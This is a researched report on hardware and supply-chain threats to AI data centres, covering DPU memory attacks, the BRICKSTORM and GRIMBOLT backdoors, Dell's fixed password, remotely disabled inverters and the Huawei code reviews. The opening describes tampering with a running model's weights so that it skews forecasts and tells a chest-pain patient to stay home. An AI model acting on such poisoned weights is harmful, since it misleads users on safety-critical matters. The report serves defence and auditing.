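In the October demonstration, the researchers changed the weights of a running model. According to Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, the altered model in one case gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers said the attack took less than a minute and the user would not notice it.

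For the attack to work, the attacker generally had to be on a network with access to a DPU or a management controller, and certain security settings had to be off. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but said the method could apply to other manufacturers' hardware. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarised the danger more broadly, as the compromise of any one component, but the demonstration supports a narrower claim about components that can reach a server's memory.

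NVIDIA told CNN that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. A spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection is an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that confines each device to the memory the operating system has assigned to it. It works only if it is turned on and configured correctly. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their value depends on how operators configure and use them.

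NVIDIA's reply describes the method fairly but understates the result. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN, said the attack was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt it. But changing a model's answers this way is more than a hypothetical scenario. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own account, presents the work as a demonstration in partnership with NVIDIA.

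In one of the two companies' studies, NVIDIA's team used a management controller to change a server's startup settings, which commonly determine whether memory protection is on. An attacker who had compromised the controller might therefore be able to switch the protection off, though neither company reported doing this. It would probably require a restart, which an attentive operator could notice.

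Eclypsium altered a model that was answering questions, not one in training. Reloading the original weights from storage would remove a change made only in memory. During training, though, the next checkpoint might save the altered weights to storage, and comparing the stored file with the copy in memory would then show no difference. Further training would keep adjusting the weights, which might weaken the effect the attacker wanted.

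Training data is also exposed in memory. In a cluster like Lablup's, an attacker with access to the servers' memory could alter the data for as long as it stayed there, much longer than an attacker inside the storage system could. The attacker could also reach checkpoints before they were stored. The memory protections in force would determine whether a compromised DPU could do either.

NVIDIA's monitoring service, DOCA Argus, runs on its BlueField DPUs and analyses a server's memory for signs of attack. Malware on the server cannot reach the monitor there. But Lyakhov and Michael compromised a device from the same family, so the monitor's reports are reliable only if the DPU's own firmware has not been compromised.

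### BRICKSTORM and the file-storage appliance

BRICKSTORM is backdoor malware that intruders install on devices after the devices have left the factory. It gives an intruder a command line on the infected device and lets them read, change and delete its files. Some versions also relay network traffic, so that the intruder seems to be connecting from inside the victim's network.

Yoder and colleagues attribute the intrusions to suspected Chinese groups, mainly one that Google calls UNC5221. The American agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security are more definite in *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), where they assess that the intruders work for the Chinese state. At one victim, the intruders had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025 and copied encryption keys from a server that handles logins.

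From March 2025, Mandiant investigated BRICKSTORM intrusions at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. The intruders had stayed undetected for 393 days on average, which was longer than many victims kept their logs. Investigators often could not establish how the intruders had first got in. The average covers only detected intrusions, so the true figure may be higher.

The intruders were careful to avoid leaving a pattern. Mandiant never saw them use the same copy of the malware or the same domain name against two victims, so a list of known malicious domains would have been little help to the next victim. They installed one copy after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to wait until a date months later before contacting them.

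They also avoided security software. In at least two cases, they used VMware's vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, to copy entire servers that held passwords. They then took files from the copies without starting them, so the security software on the copies never ran.

Many of the known BRICKSTORM infections were on VMware systems, but in September 2025 the security company Volexity found the malware on a customer's storage appliance, according to Volexity's June 2026 report, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The appliance was Storage Sync, a product of the American company Egnyte that keeps local copies of files from its cloud service. The intruders had exploited a flaw that let someone with limited access to the appliance gain full control. They had been in the victim's network for at least 18 months. Egnyte released a fix in March 2026.

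The intruders reached the appliance through the victim's remote-access system and used it mainly to relay traffic to the victim's Microsoft 365 accounts, which they opened with stolen passwords. Volexity believes they routed traffic this way to blend in with normal activity and get past rules that restrict where users may log in from.

After being removed from the appliance, the intruders came back with a stolen administrator's password for the firewall, restored their remote access and installed two more pieces of malware on a storage device from the Taiwanese company Synology. One was a newer version of BRICKSTORM, and the other was probably a spare in case the first stopped working. Volexity then discovered that a firewall at the victim's IT service provider had been infected at about the same time as the first intrusion, and concluded that the intruders had probably reached the victim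 through this provider.

None of these reports describes an attack on AI training or the alteration of stored data. The investigators found espionage, including theft of email and of code from internal repositories, and an AI laboratory would have similar material to steal. Even a slow, inconspicuous transfer of a large model's weights would take only weeks, and intruders in Mandiant's cases had more than a year on average. Because BRICKSTORM can change files, an intruder on a storage appliance could also use it to alter datasets, provided that the malware had access to them and nobody compared the files with independent hashes.

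### A fixed password in Dell's RecoverPoint

Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines keeps copies of virtual machines so that organisations can restore them after a failure. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) reported in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* that the product contained a fixed administrator username and password. With these, anyone able to reach the appliance could log in to its software installation tool, add a malicious program and take full control.

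Google's researchers found that a suspected Chinese group had used the password since at least mid-2024. They call the group UNC6201, and it overlaps with another group, UNC5221. Dell's customers had no fix until February 2026. The intruders' first route into the victims' networks is unconfirmed, but the group is known to attack devices at the edge of a network, such as remote-access systems.

The investigation began with several RecoverPoint appliances that were communicating with the intruders' servers. Mandiant's analysts saw in the logs that someone had logged in as the administrator shortly before malware appeared. They then found the administrator's password in the appliance's configuration files. The intruders had changed a genuine startup script so that their malware would run whenever the appliance restarted.

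In September 2025, the intruders replaced BRICKSTORM on these appliances with GRIMBOLT, a newer program compiled in a way that removes information analysts normally use to understand such programs. Google could not tell whether they had planned the change or were reacting to investigators.

Dell called the flaw critical and said that an older product, RecoverPoint Classic, did not have it (The Hacker News, 2026). CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 18 February, the day after Google's report, and set a deadline of 21 February for fixing it (entry reproduced by GCVE, 2026). Three days is very little time to update a recovery system, which suggests that the agency took the risk seriously.

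Dell's fixed password was more likely a careless default than a deliberate backdoor, though the effect on victims was the same. It can look like a backdoor because someone put it there on purpose and it gave access that customers had not knowingly granted. But it belonged to an ordinary tool for installing parts of Dell's software, it was in a readable file with no sign of concealment, and nothing in Google's report suggests that Dell meant outsiders to use it.

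RecoverPoint copies virtual machines, so it would more likely hold copies of a laboratory's administrative systems than its training data. Those copies may contain passwords for the main storage. An operator who examined only the equipment that directly stores or carries the training data could miss this route.

### Which audits would have caught them

The two most useful kinds of audit are examining the product for weaknesses before purchase and checking for intruders during operation.

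| Case | Before purchase | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| AMI management firmware | Expert analysis of the firmware | Check versions and look for controllers on the wrong network |
| Eclypsium's memory attack | Check that the server supports memory protection | Confirm that the protection is on, especially after updates |
| Egnyte appliance | Perhaps a specialist's test of user privileges | Watch outgoing traffic and scan the appliance's files and backups |
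| Dell RecoverPoint | Search the appliance's files for fixed passwords | Review logins to the installation tool |

Dell's password would have been the easiest to find, because finding it required no source code, microscope or knowledge of chip design. Mandiant's analysts found it by reading configuration files while investigating a break-in, after intruders had used it for more than a year and a half. A thorough buyer with access to those files could have found it before installing the appliance. The case is a good argument for running basic checks on every appliance before paying for more specialized checks.

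Analyzing AMI's firmware takes more skill. Many smaller buyers lack a specialist team like NVIDIA's, but the same firmware runs in many companies' servers, so one good analysis can protect all of them. As a simpler step, NVIDIA recommends that buyers ask suppliers how they build, test and maintain management firmware, and require the standard protections that its team found missing. An auditor can check whether those protections are present without finding every flaw whose effects they are meant to limit.

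BRICKSTORM was not on the appliances before purchase, so no examination at that stage could have found it. Yoder and colleagues recommend monitoring where appliances send data. An appliance's management address should normally contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to its maker. By that rule, a storage appliance that relayed traffic to Microsoft 365 accounts should have attracted attention. The rule is harder to apply to an appliance that legitimately uses many cloud services, and a short inspection would miss a copy of the malware set to stay inactive until a date months away.

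The other main check is scanning files and backups. Mandiant published a scanner and a set of search patterns, and several organisations discovered infections by running such patterns over their backups. In some cases the backups still contained malware that the intruders had removed from the live system. Ordinary backups cannot reveal altered drive firmware in this way because they do not include it. The search patterns may also miss a rewritten program such as GRIMBOLT.

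Comparing an appliance's files with the manufacturer's originals might remain effective for longer. On the Dell appliances and at the victim CISA investigated, the intruders had modified a genuine startup file to launch their malware. An owner with a trustworthy list of hashes from the manufacturer could have noticed the change without knowing anything about BRICKSTORM. The comparison should run from another machine or on a copy of the disk, because an intruder with full control of the appliance could falsify its output.

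A check of suppliers' nationality would not have flagged AMI, NVIDIA, Egnyte or Dell, which are all American. Even a perfect audit of Egnyte's appliance would have missed the infected firewall at the IT service provider. To find it, the victim would have needed to examine the provider's security, or at least to restrict and record what the provider's accounts could do inside the victim's network.

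## Equipment that can be switched off from a distance

The intruders in the Egnyte and Dell appliances wanted the equipment to keep working, because they were using it to spy. Someone who wants to stop a data centre needs less access and may not need a backdoor. Many devices accept updates and commands from their manufacturers as part of normal service, and the same channels can be used to disable them remotely. Remote disabling is best documented in power equipment, though owners of data storage have also lost the use of their devices in similar ways.

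### Who can stop a device

A faulty or malicious firmware update can stop a device altogether. A licence check makes the device confirm that its owner is allowed to use it, sometimes under a contract between the manufacturer and a distributor that the owner has never seen. A cloud account lets people monitor equipment and change its settings over the internet. An undocumented radio, such as a mobile-phone modem, could let commands bypass the owner's firewall.

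| Route | Who controls it | Effect of cutting the owner's network connection |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | The manufacturer, or an intruder in its update system | Blocks harmful updates, but also security fixes |
| Licence check | The manufacturer, perhaps on a distributor's behalf | Could itself stop a device that must renew its permission online |
| Cloud account | The owner, installer and manufacturer, or anyone who gets past the login | Blocks commands |
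| Undocumented radio | Whoever fitted it or knows how to reach it | None, because the radio has its own connection |

A stop date already hidden in the firmware would need no connection at all.

### Batteries and inverters in a data centre

Batteries supply direct current, while the grid and most data-centre equipment use alternating current. An inverter converts one into the other. In an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), batteries and an inverter take over when the grid fails, usually for a few minutes until generators start. Some sites also have a battery energy storage system, a much larger installation that can supply power for an hour or more and exchange it with the grid.

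A cybersecurity product manager quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Standardisation is making US BESS an easy target for cyberattacks* (2026) names three parts of a battery storage system that can receive commands: the battery management system, which protects the cells; the power conversion system, which contains the inverter; and the energy management system, which decides when to charge and discharge. The cells themselves, which hold the energy, cannot receive commands. *Battery & Energy Storage Systems*, from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, calls the power conversion system a key component because it controls the flow of energy in both directions and communicates with higher-level systems. The laboratory considers the battery management system critical for safety but notes that operators can isolate it from communication.

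If someone switched off a data centre's backup inverters, the grid would usually keep supplying the servers. At the next power cut, however, the servers would stop before the generators had started. Lablup's interrupted training runs lost about an hour each on average, so a single outage would be a setback but not a disaster. Repeated outages would be worse. A sudden power cut also affects every drive in the building at once, and redundancy works best when drives fail separately.

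### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. The affected inverters were in the US, the UK and Pakistan, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. Their screens showed the message "Not allowed to use", according to Swissinfo's *Cyber flaws in solar systems pose risks to Swiss power grid*, which attributes the shutdown to a commercial dispute.

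The dispute was over who could sell Deye's products in the United States. The American company Sol-Ark told heise online that the affected inverters did not carry its brand, and blamed unauthorised sales of Deye-branded units in the United States and Puerto Rico. It said it had no control over Deye's actions. heise online's *Photovoltaics* also reports that Deye told owners to contact their seller or Deye itself to obtain regulatory approval. This suggests a safety or certification problem, but two of Sol-Ark's competitors, EG4 Electronics and its partner Luxpowertek, noted in a joint statement that the messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements (EG4 Electronics, 2024). Both competitors stood to gain customers, but any owner could check their claim by reading the messages.

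BornCity interpreted Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet and that only units without a connection would keep working. This interpretation was not based on an analysis of the firmware. Deye may have sent a command, or the inverters may have failed a licence check already built into them. Disconnecting an inverter would block a command but might not prevent a failed licence check.

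Sol-Ark offered the affected owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. A household can manage with that, but a data centre might wait months for replacement backup inverters to be delivered and installed.

Deye also stopped some inverters through an update. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports complaints from owners in Germany that their small solar systems stopped supplying electricity after an automatic firmware update. The problem seemed to affect mainly people who had not connected an external relay, a safety part that Deye had supplied after its inverters failed to meet a German standard, so the company may have had a good reason for the change. The update arrived even where owners had blocked a particular internet address in their firewalls. An operator isolating equipment should therefore block all outside traffic except what is necessary, rather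 than try to list the manufacturer's addresses.

Outsiders can sometimes use the manufacturer's channels too. Marlon Starkloff, of the German security company Jakkaru, found a vulnerability in the cloud service of Sungrow, another large Chinese inverter maker. Root.cz's *Přihlášení bez hesla* ("Login without a password") explains that the flaw gave access to other people's accounts, including administrators' accounts. An attacker could have switched connected inverters and batteries on or off, or loaded altered firmware onto them, which is much the same control as Sungrow itself had. Starkloff said Sungrow fixed the flaw within a day, and the article mentions no attacks that used it.

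### The reported radios

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American specialists who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. According to the article, which the South African site TechCentral republished, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Utilities usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall and let someone switch the inverters off or change their settings.

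The account comes entirely from two unnamed people, and only one of them described the batteries. They would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the specialists had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the specialists had examined, so nobody can work out how common the radios were. The article included no photographs, part numbers or measurements, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the finds.

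The Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, and that buyers needed to know about undocumented functions even though these might not have "malicious intent". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements".

Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". A reader of his blog offered an innocent explanation: manufacturers save money by putting the same general-purpose chip, with its radios, into many products. That could explain an unused radio, but it would be less convincing for a modem with an active mobile subscription. Reuters did not report whether the modems had one.

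The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Bloomberg's Supermicro story, although an unexpected modem is much easier to photograph and identify than an altered circuit inside a chip. In January 2026, the consultant Peter Fox-Penner told Energy-Storage.news that there had been "documented cases" of hidden communication equipment in Chinese inverters, but he gave no technical details that would strengthen the earlier report. The specialists plausibly found undocumented radios, but it is unknown whether anyone put them there to switch off the equipment.

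### Duke Energy and the Marine base

Some owners have removed Chinese equipment even though no one had reported finding a backdoor in it. In December 2023, the American utility Duke Energy disconnected batteries made by CATL, a large Chinese manufacturer, at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. According to Martina (2023), lawmakers and experts had raised concerns about the company's links to China's ruling Communist Party. ETN News' *US utility disconnects CATL batteries citing security concerns, sparking row* reports that CATL reacted angrily.

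RenewEconomy's *CATL big battery to be removed from US Marine base* reports that the CATL battery at the Marine base could supply 11 megawatts for one hour. It had started operating only in March 2023. In February 2024, Duke Energy told Reuters that it would permanently decommission the battery and phase out CATL products at its civilian projects too (Martina, *Duke Energy to remove Chinese battery giant CATL from Marine Corps Base*). According to SupplyChainBrain, the company plans to use a domestic or allied supplier instead and to move away from CATL's storage technology by 2027.

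The removal is evidence of political pressure and of how seriously Congress took the risk, but not that CATL could have shut down the base's power. Disconnecting the battery also left the base without it, as a remote shutdown would have, though Duke could choose the time and prepare.

### The FCC's inverter decision

On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The decision followed a finding by a group of government agencies convened by the White House. The group feared that connected inverters "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters", collect data or give foreign governments remote access. It also objected to US dependence on foreign supplies. The published reasons do not include a confirmed attack.

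A listed product cannot get the FCC approval that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The rule applies whatever the producer's nationality, so it also covers inverters that American companies build abroad. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* links the decision to AI because inverters are part of the infrastructure that powers AI data centres.

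The rule does little about remote disabling in equipment already in use. It applies to new models, and the FCC said that people could keep devices they had bought and that shops could keep selling models it had already approved. The FCC also let manufacturers keep updating the software and firmware of approved models until at least January 2029. Stopping updates would have left the inverters without security fixes, but allowing them leaves manufacturers a way to disable the equipment.

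Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but the application does not include a security test. *It Happened* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Stoel Rives, found no requirement for a code audit or independent verification of the firmware. Applicants must disclose their owners, components and software sources, and commit to a plan for manufacturing in the United States. Disclosure may help the government assess a supplier, but an American factory could still install firmware that accepts a shutdown command from abroad.

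On 20 August, the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that can both supply power to the grid and communicate remotely, by cable or by radio. The Department of War had concluded that other inverters posed only local risks, which their owners could generally manage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, advises that an ordinary data-centre UPS is now less likely to fall under the rule. The narrower rule makes sense if the aim is to protect the national grid, but the main danger for an AI laboratory is the failure of its own UPS, and it will have to manage that risk itself.

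### Isolation or replacement

The Internet Governance Project, which questioned the danger from Chinese flash chips, is also sceptical about the danger from Chinese batteries. For *Battery Energy Storage Systems from China*, Villarreal studied the components, interviewed people in the industry and modelled possible attacks. Villarreal found little evidence of a serious national security risk and concluded that, at worst, an attack on a Chinese battery system would affect the battery but not the wider grid. Villarreal suggests buyers could reduce the remaining risk by combining Chinese battery modules with control systems from their own or a friendly country.

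Idaho National Laboratory takes the threat more seriously. Its *Battery Energy Storage System (BESS) Supply Chain Analysis* warns that many companies keep communication links to each site and that an attack through one of them could have cascading effects on the grid. It states that 90% of inverters in the United States come from China. The laboratory's full report, *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), words this more loosely, as inverters built either in China or with Chinese parts. The figure therefore measures dependence on Chinese suppliers, not the share of inverters that Chinese companies can control.

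The disagreement is partly about scale. Villarreal's conclusion is plausible for one battery system, because a grid routinely copes with the loss of a single installation. It is less convincing if one company can send the same command to thousands of sites. Experts told Reuters that control over three to four gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. An industry association estimated that Chinese-made inverters served more than 200 gigawatts of European solar power, so an attacker would need to control at most 2% of that capacity. The association represents European competitors of the Chinese manufacturers, but even if its estimate were double the true figure, the share would be at most 4%.

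A data centre could suffer even if Villarreal is right that the damage stops at the battery. The grid would be safe, but a laboratory that depends on that battery would still lose its backup power.

The two sides largely agree on the remedy. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) argues that the usual concern about where battery cells come from is misplaced, because the digital controls pose the greater risk. Like Villarreal, the laboratory would focus on who controls the equipment. It says wholesale replacement would be complex and costly, and expects domestic manufacturing to take more than ten years to become a solution. Engineers can limit the worst consequences now, for example by restricting what a remote command can do.

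Replacing a device makes more sense when it cannot work without its manufacturer's cloud service, or when the owner suspects it contains a hidden radio. According to Swissinfo, Huawei told Swiss television that customers could run its inverters offline, but cybersecurity experts consider this often impractical. Keeping equipment offline also doesn't protect a buyer if deliveries stop. UA.News' *Rystad* (2026), a second-hand summary of research by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports that China supplied half of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, and that no other country could replace that volume.

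American policy now allows for both remedies. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an August executive order, covers battery storage and UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. If the Secretary of Energy finds that equipment from certain foreign suppliers is too dangerous, the owner may have to isolate, monitor or remove it, even if it is already installed. The Secretary must first consider whether safe replacements are available. How far the order applies to data centres is still unclear, and Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* (2026) lists UPS systems among the unresolved questions. The Department of Energy has until 24 December 2026 to publish its rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). Trabish's *Trump ban on foreign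 grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (2026) reports that industry representatives want those rules to depend on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from.

### The My Book Live erasures

Attackers can also wipe storage equipment from a distance. In June 2021, they erased files on Western Digital's My Book Live drives, home storage devices that owners could reach over the internet. They did this to drives around the world by triggering the factory reset, a maintenance function that erases a device's contents and returns it to its original state.

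The reset should have required an administrator's password. Western Digital traced the flaw to April 2011, when its programmers reorganised the code that checked logins and left this function without a check. Attackers also used a second flaw, which researchers had disclosed in 2018, to run their own commands on some drives. The company had released its last firmware update for the product in 2015, so it never fixed either flaw. The attackers connected directly to drives exposed to the internet, and Western Digital found no sign that anyone had broken into its cloud service or update servers.

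Nobody has established why the attackers erased the files. The security company Censys suggested that rival groups might have been fighting over drives that one of them already controlled. Western Digital offered data recovery and a trade-in programme, but owners with no other copy were far from certain to get their files back.

These drives were consumer products that nobody would use to build a training cluster. But professional storage also needs functions that erase data, such as the instant wipe on self-encrypting drives. Lablup kept its checkpoints on one shared system, where an attacker with the right administrator account might have been able to delete them all.

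### Vendors leaving Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted technology exports to Russia, and many manufacturers stopped doing business there. Dell, HPE and IBM, which sell storage systems to large organisations, suspended sales within weeks and later wound down their operations there. Their Russian customers lost the manufacturers' technical support, spare parts and regular updates.

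The equipment could keep running, so the loss was gradual. Drives wear out, and an array that has used up its spares can survive only a limited number of further failures. Without updates, newly discovered vulnerabilities stay unpatched. Some storage systems accept only drives that carry the vendor's own firmware, which makes substitutes harder to use. Russia legalised imports without the manufacturers' consent, though buyers in such a market risk getting counterfeit parts.

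For these customers, the risk came from the equipment being American. A Chinese laboratory that depends on American storage, or an American one that depends on Chinese batteries, could face the same problem if relations between the countries worsened.

### Sabotage, lockout and sanctions

The My Book Live erasures were sabotage, because outsiders with no right to use the devices destroyed the data on them. The Deye case was a commercial lockout, if the exclusivity messages reflect the company's reasons. In the withdrawal from Russia, companies stopped providing services, partly because of legal sanctions and partly by their own choice, but they did not send a harmful command. Equipment becomes unavailable in all three cases, but the owner needs different protection against each.

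Good network isolation would have protected the My Book Live drives. A buyer can reduce the risk of a lockout by checking that the seller is authorised and requiring a contract that forbids the manufacturer from disabling equipment during a dispute. If government sanctions prohibit the manufacturer from providing support, such a contract is of little use, and the owner needs spare parts, saved copies of firmware, licences that do not expire and staff who can make repairs.

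Isolation can make the last problem worse, because equipment that never connects to its manufacturer may miss security fixes while they are still available. An operator can download an update on another machine, check its signature and try it on a spare device before carrying it to the isolated network. This takes more work than automatic updating, but it gives the operator a chance to catch an update that would disable the equipment.

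### Testing without outside connections

An operator can test much of this risk without source code. The simplest test is to run the equipment with every outside connection cut, including the internet, the vendor's support line and any modem the vendor has installed. WilmerHale similarly advises checking whether a site can operate without vendor support.

A short offline test can miss devices that check their licences only at startup or once a month, so the test should include a full restart and last longer than the longest licence period. To test storage, the operator should, without outside help, save a checkpoint, replace a drive, let the system rebuild its redundancy and restart training from the saved copy. To test power, staff should cut the grid supply during planned maintenance and confirm that the isolated batteries carry the load until the generators start. They can also set the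 clock forward on a spare unit to check whether it is programmed to stop on a certain date, although this would not reveal a trigger based on operating hours.

Unplugging cables does not disconnect a hidden radio. Phil Tonkin of the industrial security company Dragos told Energy-Storage.news that nobody can exploit a hidden backdoor if it cannot communicate with its controller and nobody else can gain access to it. Isolation can stop a backdoor that waits for a command, but only if the owner finds every way in. An auditor can measure radio signals around a running device, but a receiver that only listens may emit none. It is therefore also useful to open a sample and look for modems and antennas, which is far easier than inspecting transistors. The inventory that the buyer requests should cover hardware as well as software. The Department of Energy told Reuters that it was working on inventories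 of software components, which would not necessarily list a radio.

Passing these tests shows only that a particular unit works offline with its current firmware, so the operator should repeat them after major updates. A recent checkpoint stored on another manufacturer's equipment, under separate administrator accounts, provides protection even if a test misses something. Copying a checkpoint as large as Lablup's over a ten-gigabit connection would take less than 20 minutes, and doing so daily would limit the loss to about a day of training.

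## Government testing of imported equipment: Huawei in Britain and Micron in China

Offline tests can show whether equipment works without contacting its manufacturer, but not what else its software might do. An examiner needs the manufacturer's code to find that out, and few buyers are important enough to demand it, though governments sometimes are. From 2010, specialists in Britain examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2023, the Chinese government reviewed the products of Micron, an American maker of memory chips and drives.

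| | Huawei in Britain | Micron in China |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous from November 2010 | 31 March to 21 May 2023 |
| Examiners | Staff of a centre that Huawei owned and British intelligence supervised | China's Cybersecurity Review Office |
| Access to source code | Yes, but apparently incomplete until 2017 | Not disclosed |
| Published evidence | Detailed yearly reports from 2015 | None |
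| Outcome | Removal from 5G networks by 2027 | Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying |

Huawei's equipment carried phone and broadband traffic, so the British reviewers did not examine storage. But anyone reviewing a drive maker's firmware would face the same difficulties.

### A test centre that belonged to Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei owned and funded, opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between the company and the British government. In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected. Its members had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, ran the centre. According to the UK Government's reply (2013), the committee thought a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

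The government's national security adviser reviewed the centre that year and rejected this idea, The Independent reported. Instead, GCHQ would direct senior appointments and the government would strengthen its supervision of the centre, according to the UK Government's *Written statement to Parliament*.

An oversight board began work in early 2014. In later years it was chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and British phone companies. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The board's terms of reference are in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

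At the end of 2018, the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. That year they finished examining 39 products and three larger network designs. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

The staff normally sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, which made it hard for Huawei to suppress them. In 2019, they delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so British phone companies could protect themselves first. Huawei therefore had to accept that an intelligence agency might learn of flaws in its products before Huawei did. The same concern arose over the American agencies that may have kept drive makers' source code after security audits.

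Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, which covered matters such as budgets, recruitment and reporting. The NCSC assessed the quality of the technical work separately.

The auditors found mostly small problems. In 2019, Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the phone companies did, but all three concerned low-impact issues. Huawei also missed the deadline for three of 27 software requests, and one of these delays held up an examination. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. This problem is more serious because a manufacturer that can influence the choice could keep its worst product away from the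 examiners.

### Matching the code to the running software

The centre's examiners read source code, but the phone networks ran binaries, the machine code that Huawei had compiled in China. If the binaries came from different source code, the examiners could have approved software that nobody used.

The solution was for the centre itself to build each product from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's binary. The two could differ, as long as the examiners could explain any differences. The NCSC called this binary equivalence.

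The centre first tried to rebuild a complete product from Huawei's code in 2011, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have provided it since 2017.

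The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, accepted that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". That judgment is open to doubt because the examiners were apparently still working with incomplete code at the time and could not confirm that it matched the software in use.

Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei built its software in a disorderly way. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Many of its tools were long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same source code. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. By early 2019, the centre had matched only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did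 not have.

The examiners had reported many of these faults to Huawei in 2016, but the company had rejected their findings. Huawei later improved the process for some products. The centre matched eight builds in 2019, and Huawei supplied eight that met the requirement in 2020. But in its 2020 report, the board still described the matching as a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of how Huawei made software.

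The NCSC pointed out that a match between Huawei's binary and the copy built by the centre does not show that the code is secure. A match may not even rule out a hidden addition, because the centre had to use Huawei's build tools. If one of those tools inserted a backdoor, the same backdoor could appear in both binaries.

An examiner could build a drive's firmware from source and compare it with the update file that the manufacturer distributes. But confirming that a particular drive runs that firmware also requires a trustworthy way to read the installed firmware back, which many drives lack.

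### Old components and unsafe code

The HCSEC Oversight Board lowered its assurance in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). In 2019 it again offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The board was judging Huawei's engineering and did not mean that British networks had become less safe. It thought operators could protect themselves better because they knew about the faults.

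The examiners found the most striking evidence in two versions of the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network. They looked for copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code. Programmers should keep one current copy so that they can fix a newly discovered flaw in one place.

The earlier version of the software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL from four releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. The later version had only six full and 17 partial copies. It still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006, which an attacker could have exploited without needing a backdoor.

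The examiners also looked at how the software copied data in memory. Some standard functions do not check whether the data will fit, which can lead to the kind of flaw that NVIDIA's team exploited in AMI's management firmware. Huawei's own rules required safer functions, but on one circuit board that handled untrusted traffic, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions and 22% of those to another used the unsafe versions.

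In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe version. Someone reading the code would see the approved name and might assume the program was safe. The NCSC thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. Concealment is normally a reason to suspect a backdoor, but these programmers may just have wanted their code to appear to follow company rules.

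The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The NCSC thought Huawei had set a budget without a plan for the improvements. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed many individual faults, but the board saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

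In 2019 the centre discovered critical flaws in some of Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei's fix added a command that could turn off a layer of protective checks. An investigator who didn't know the command's history might well have taken it for a backdoor, but the NCSC attributed it to "a complete lack of security awareness".

It is hard to say how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Britain may have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. A company under such scrutiny will have more known flaws. The NCSC judged Huawei against good industry practice, which is a fair standard, but the board's reports do not measure how well other manufacturers met it.

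### Poor engineering or state interference

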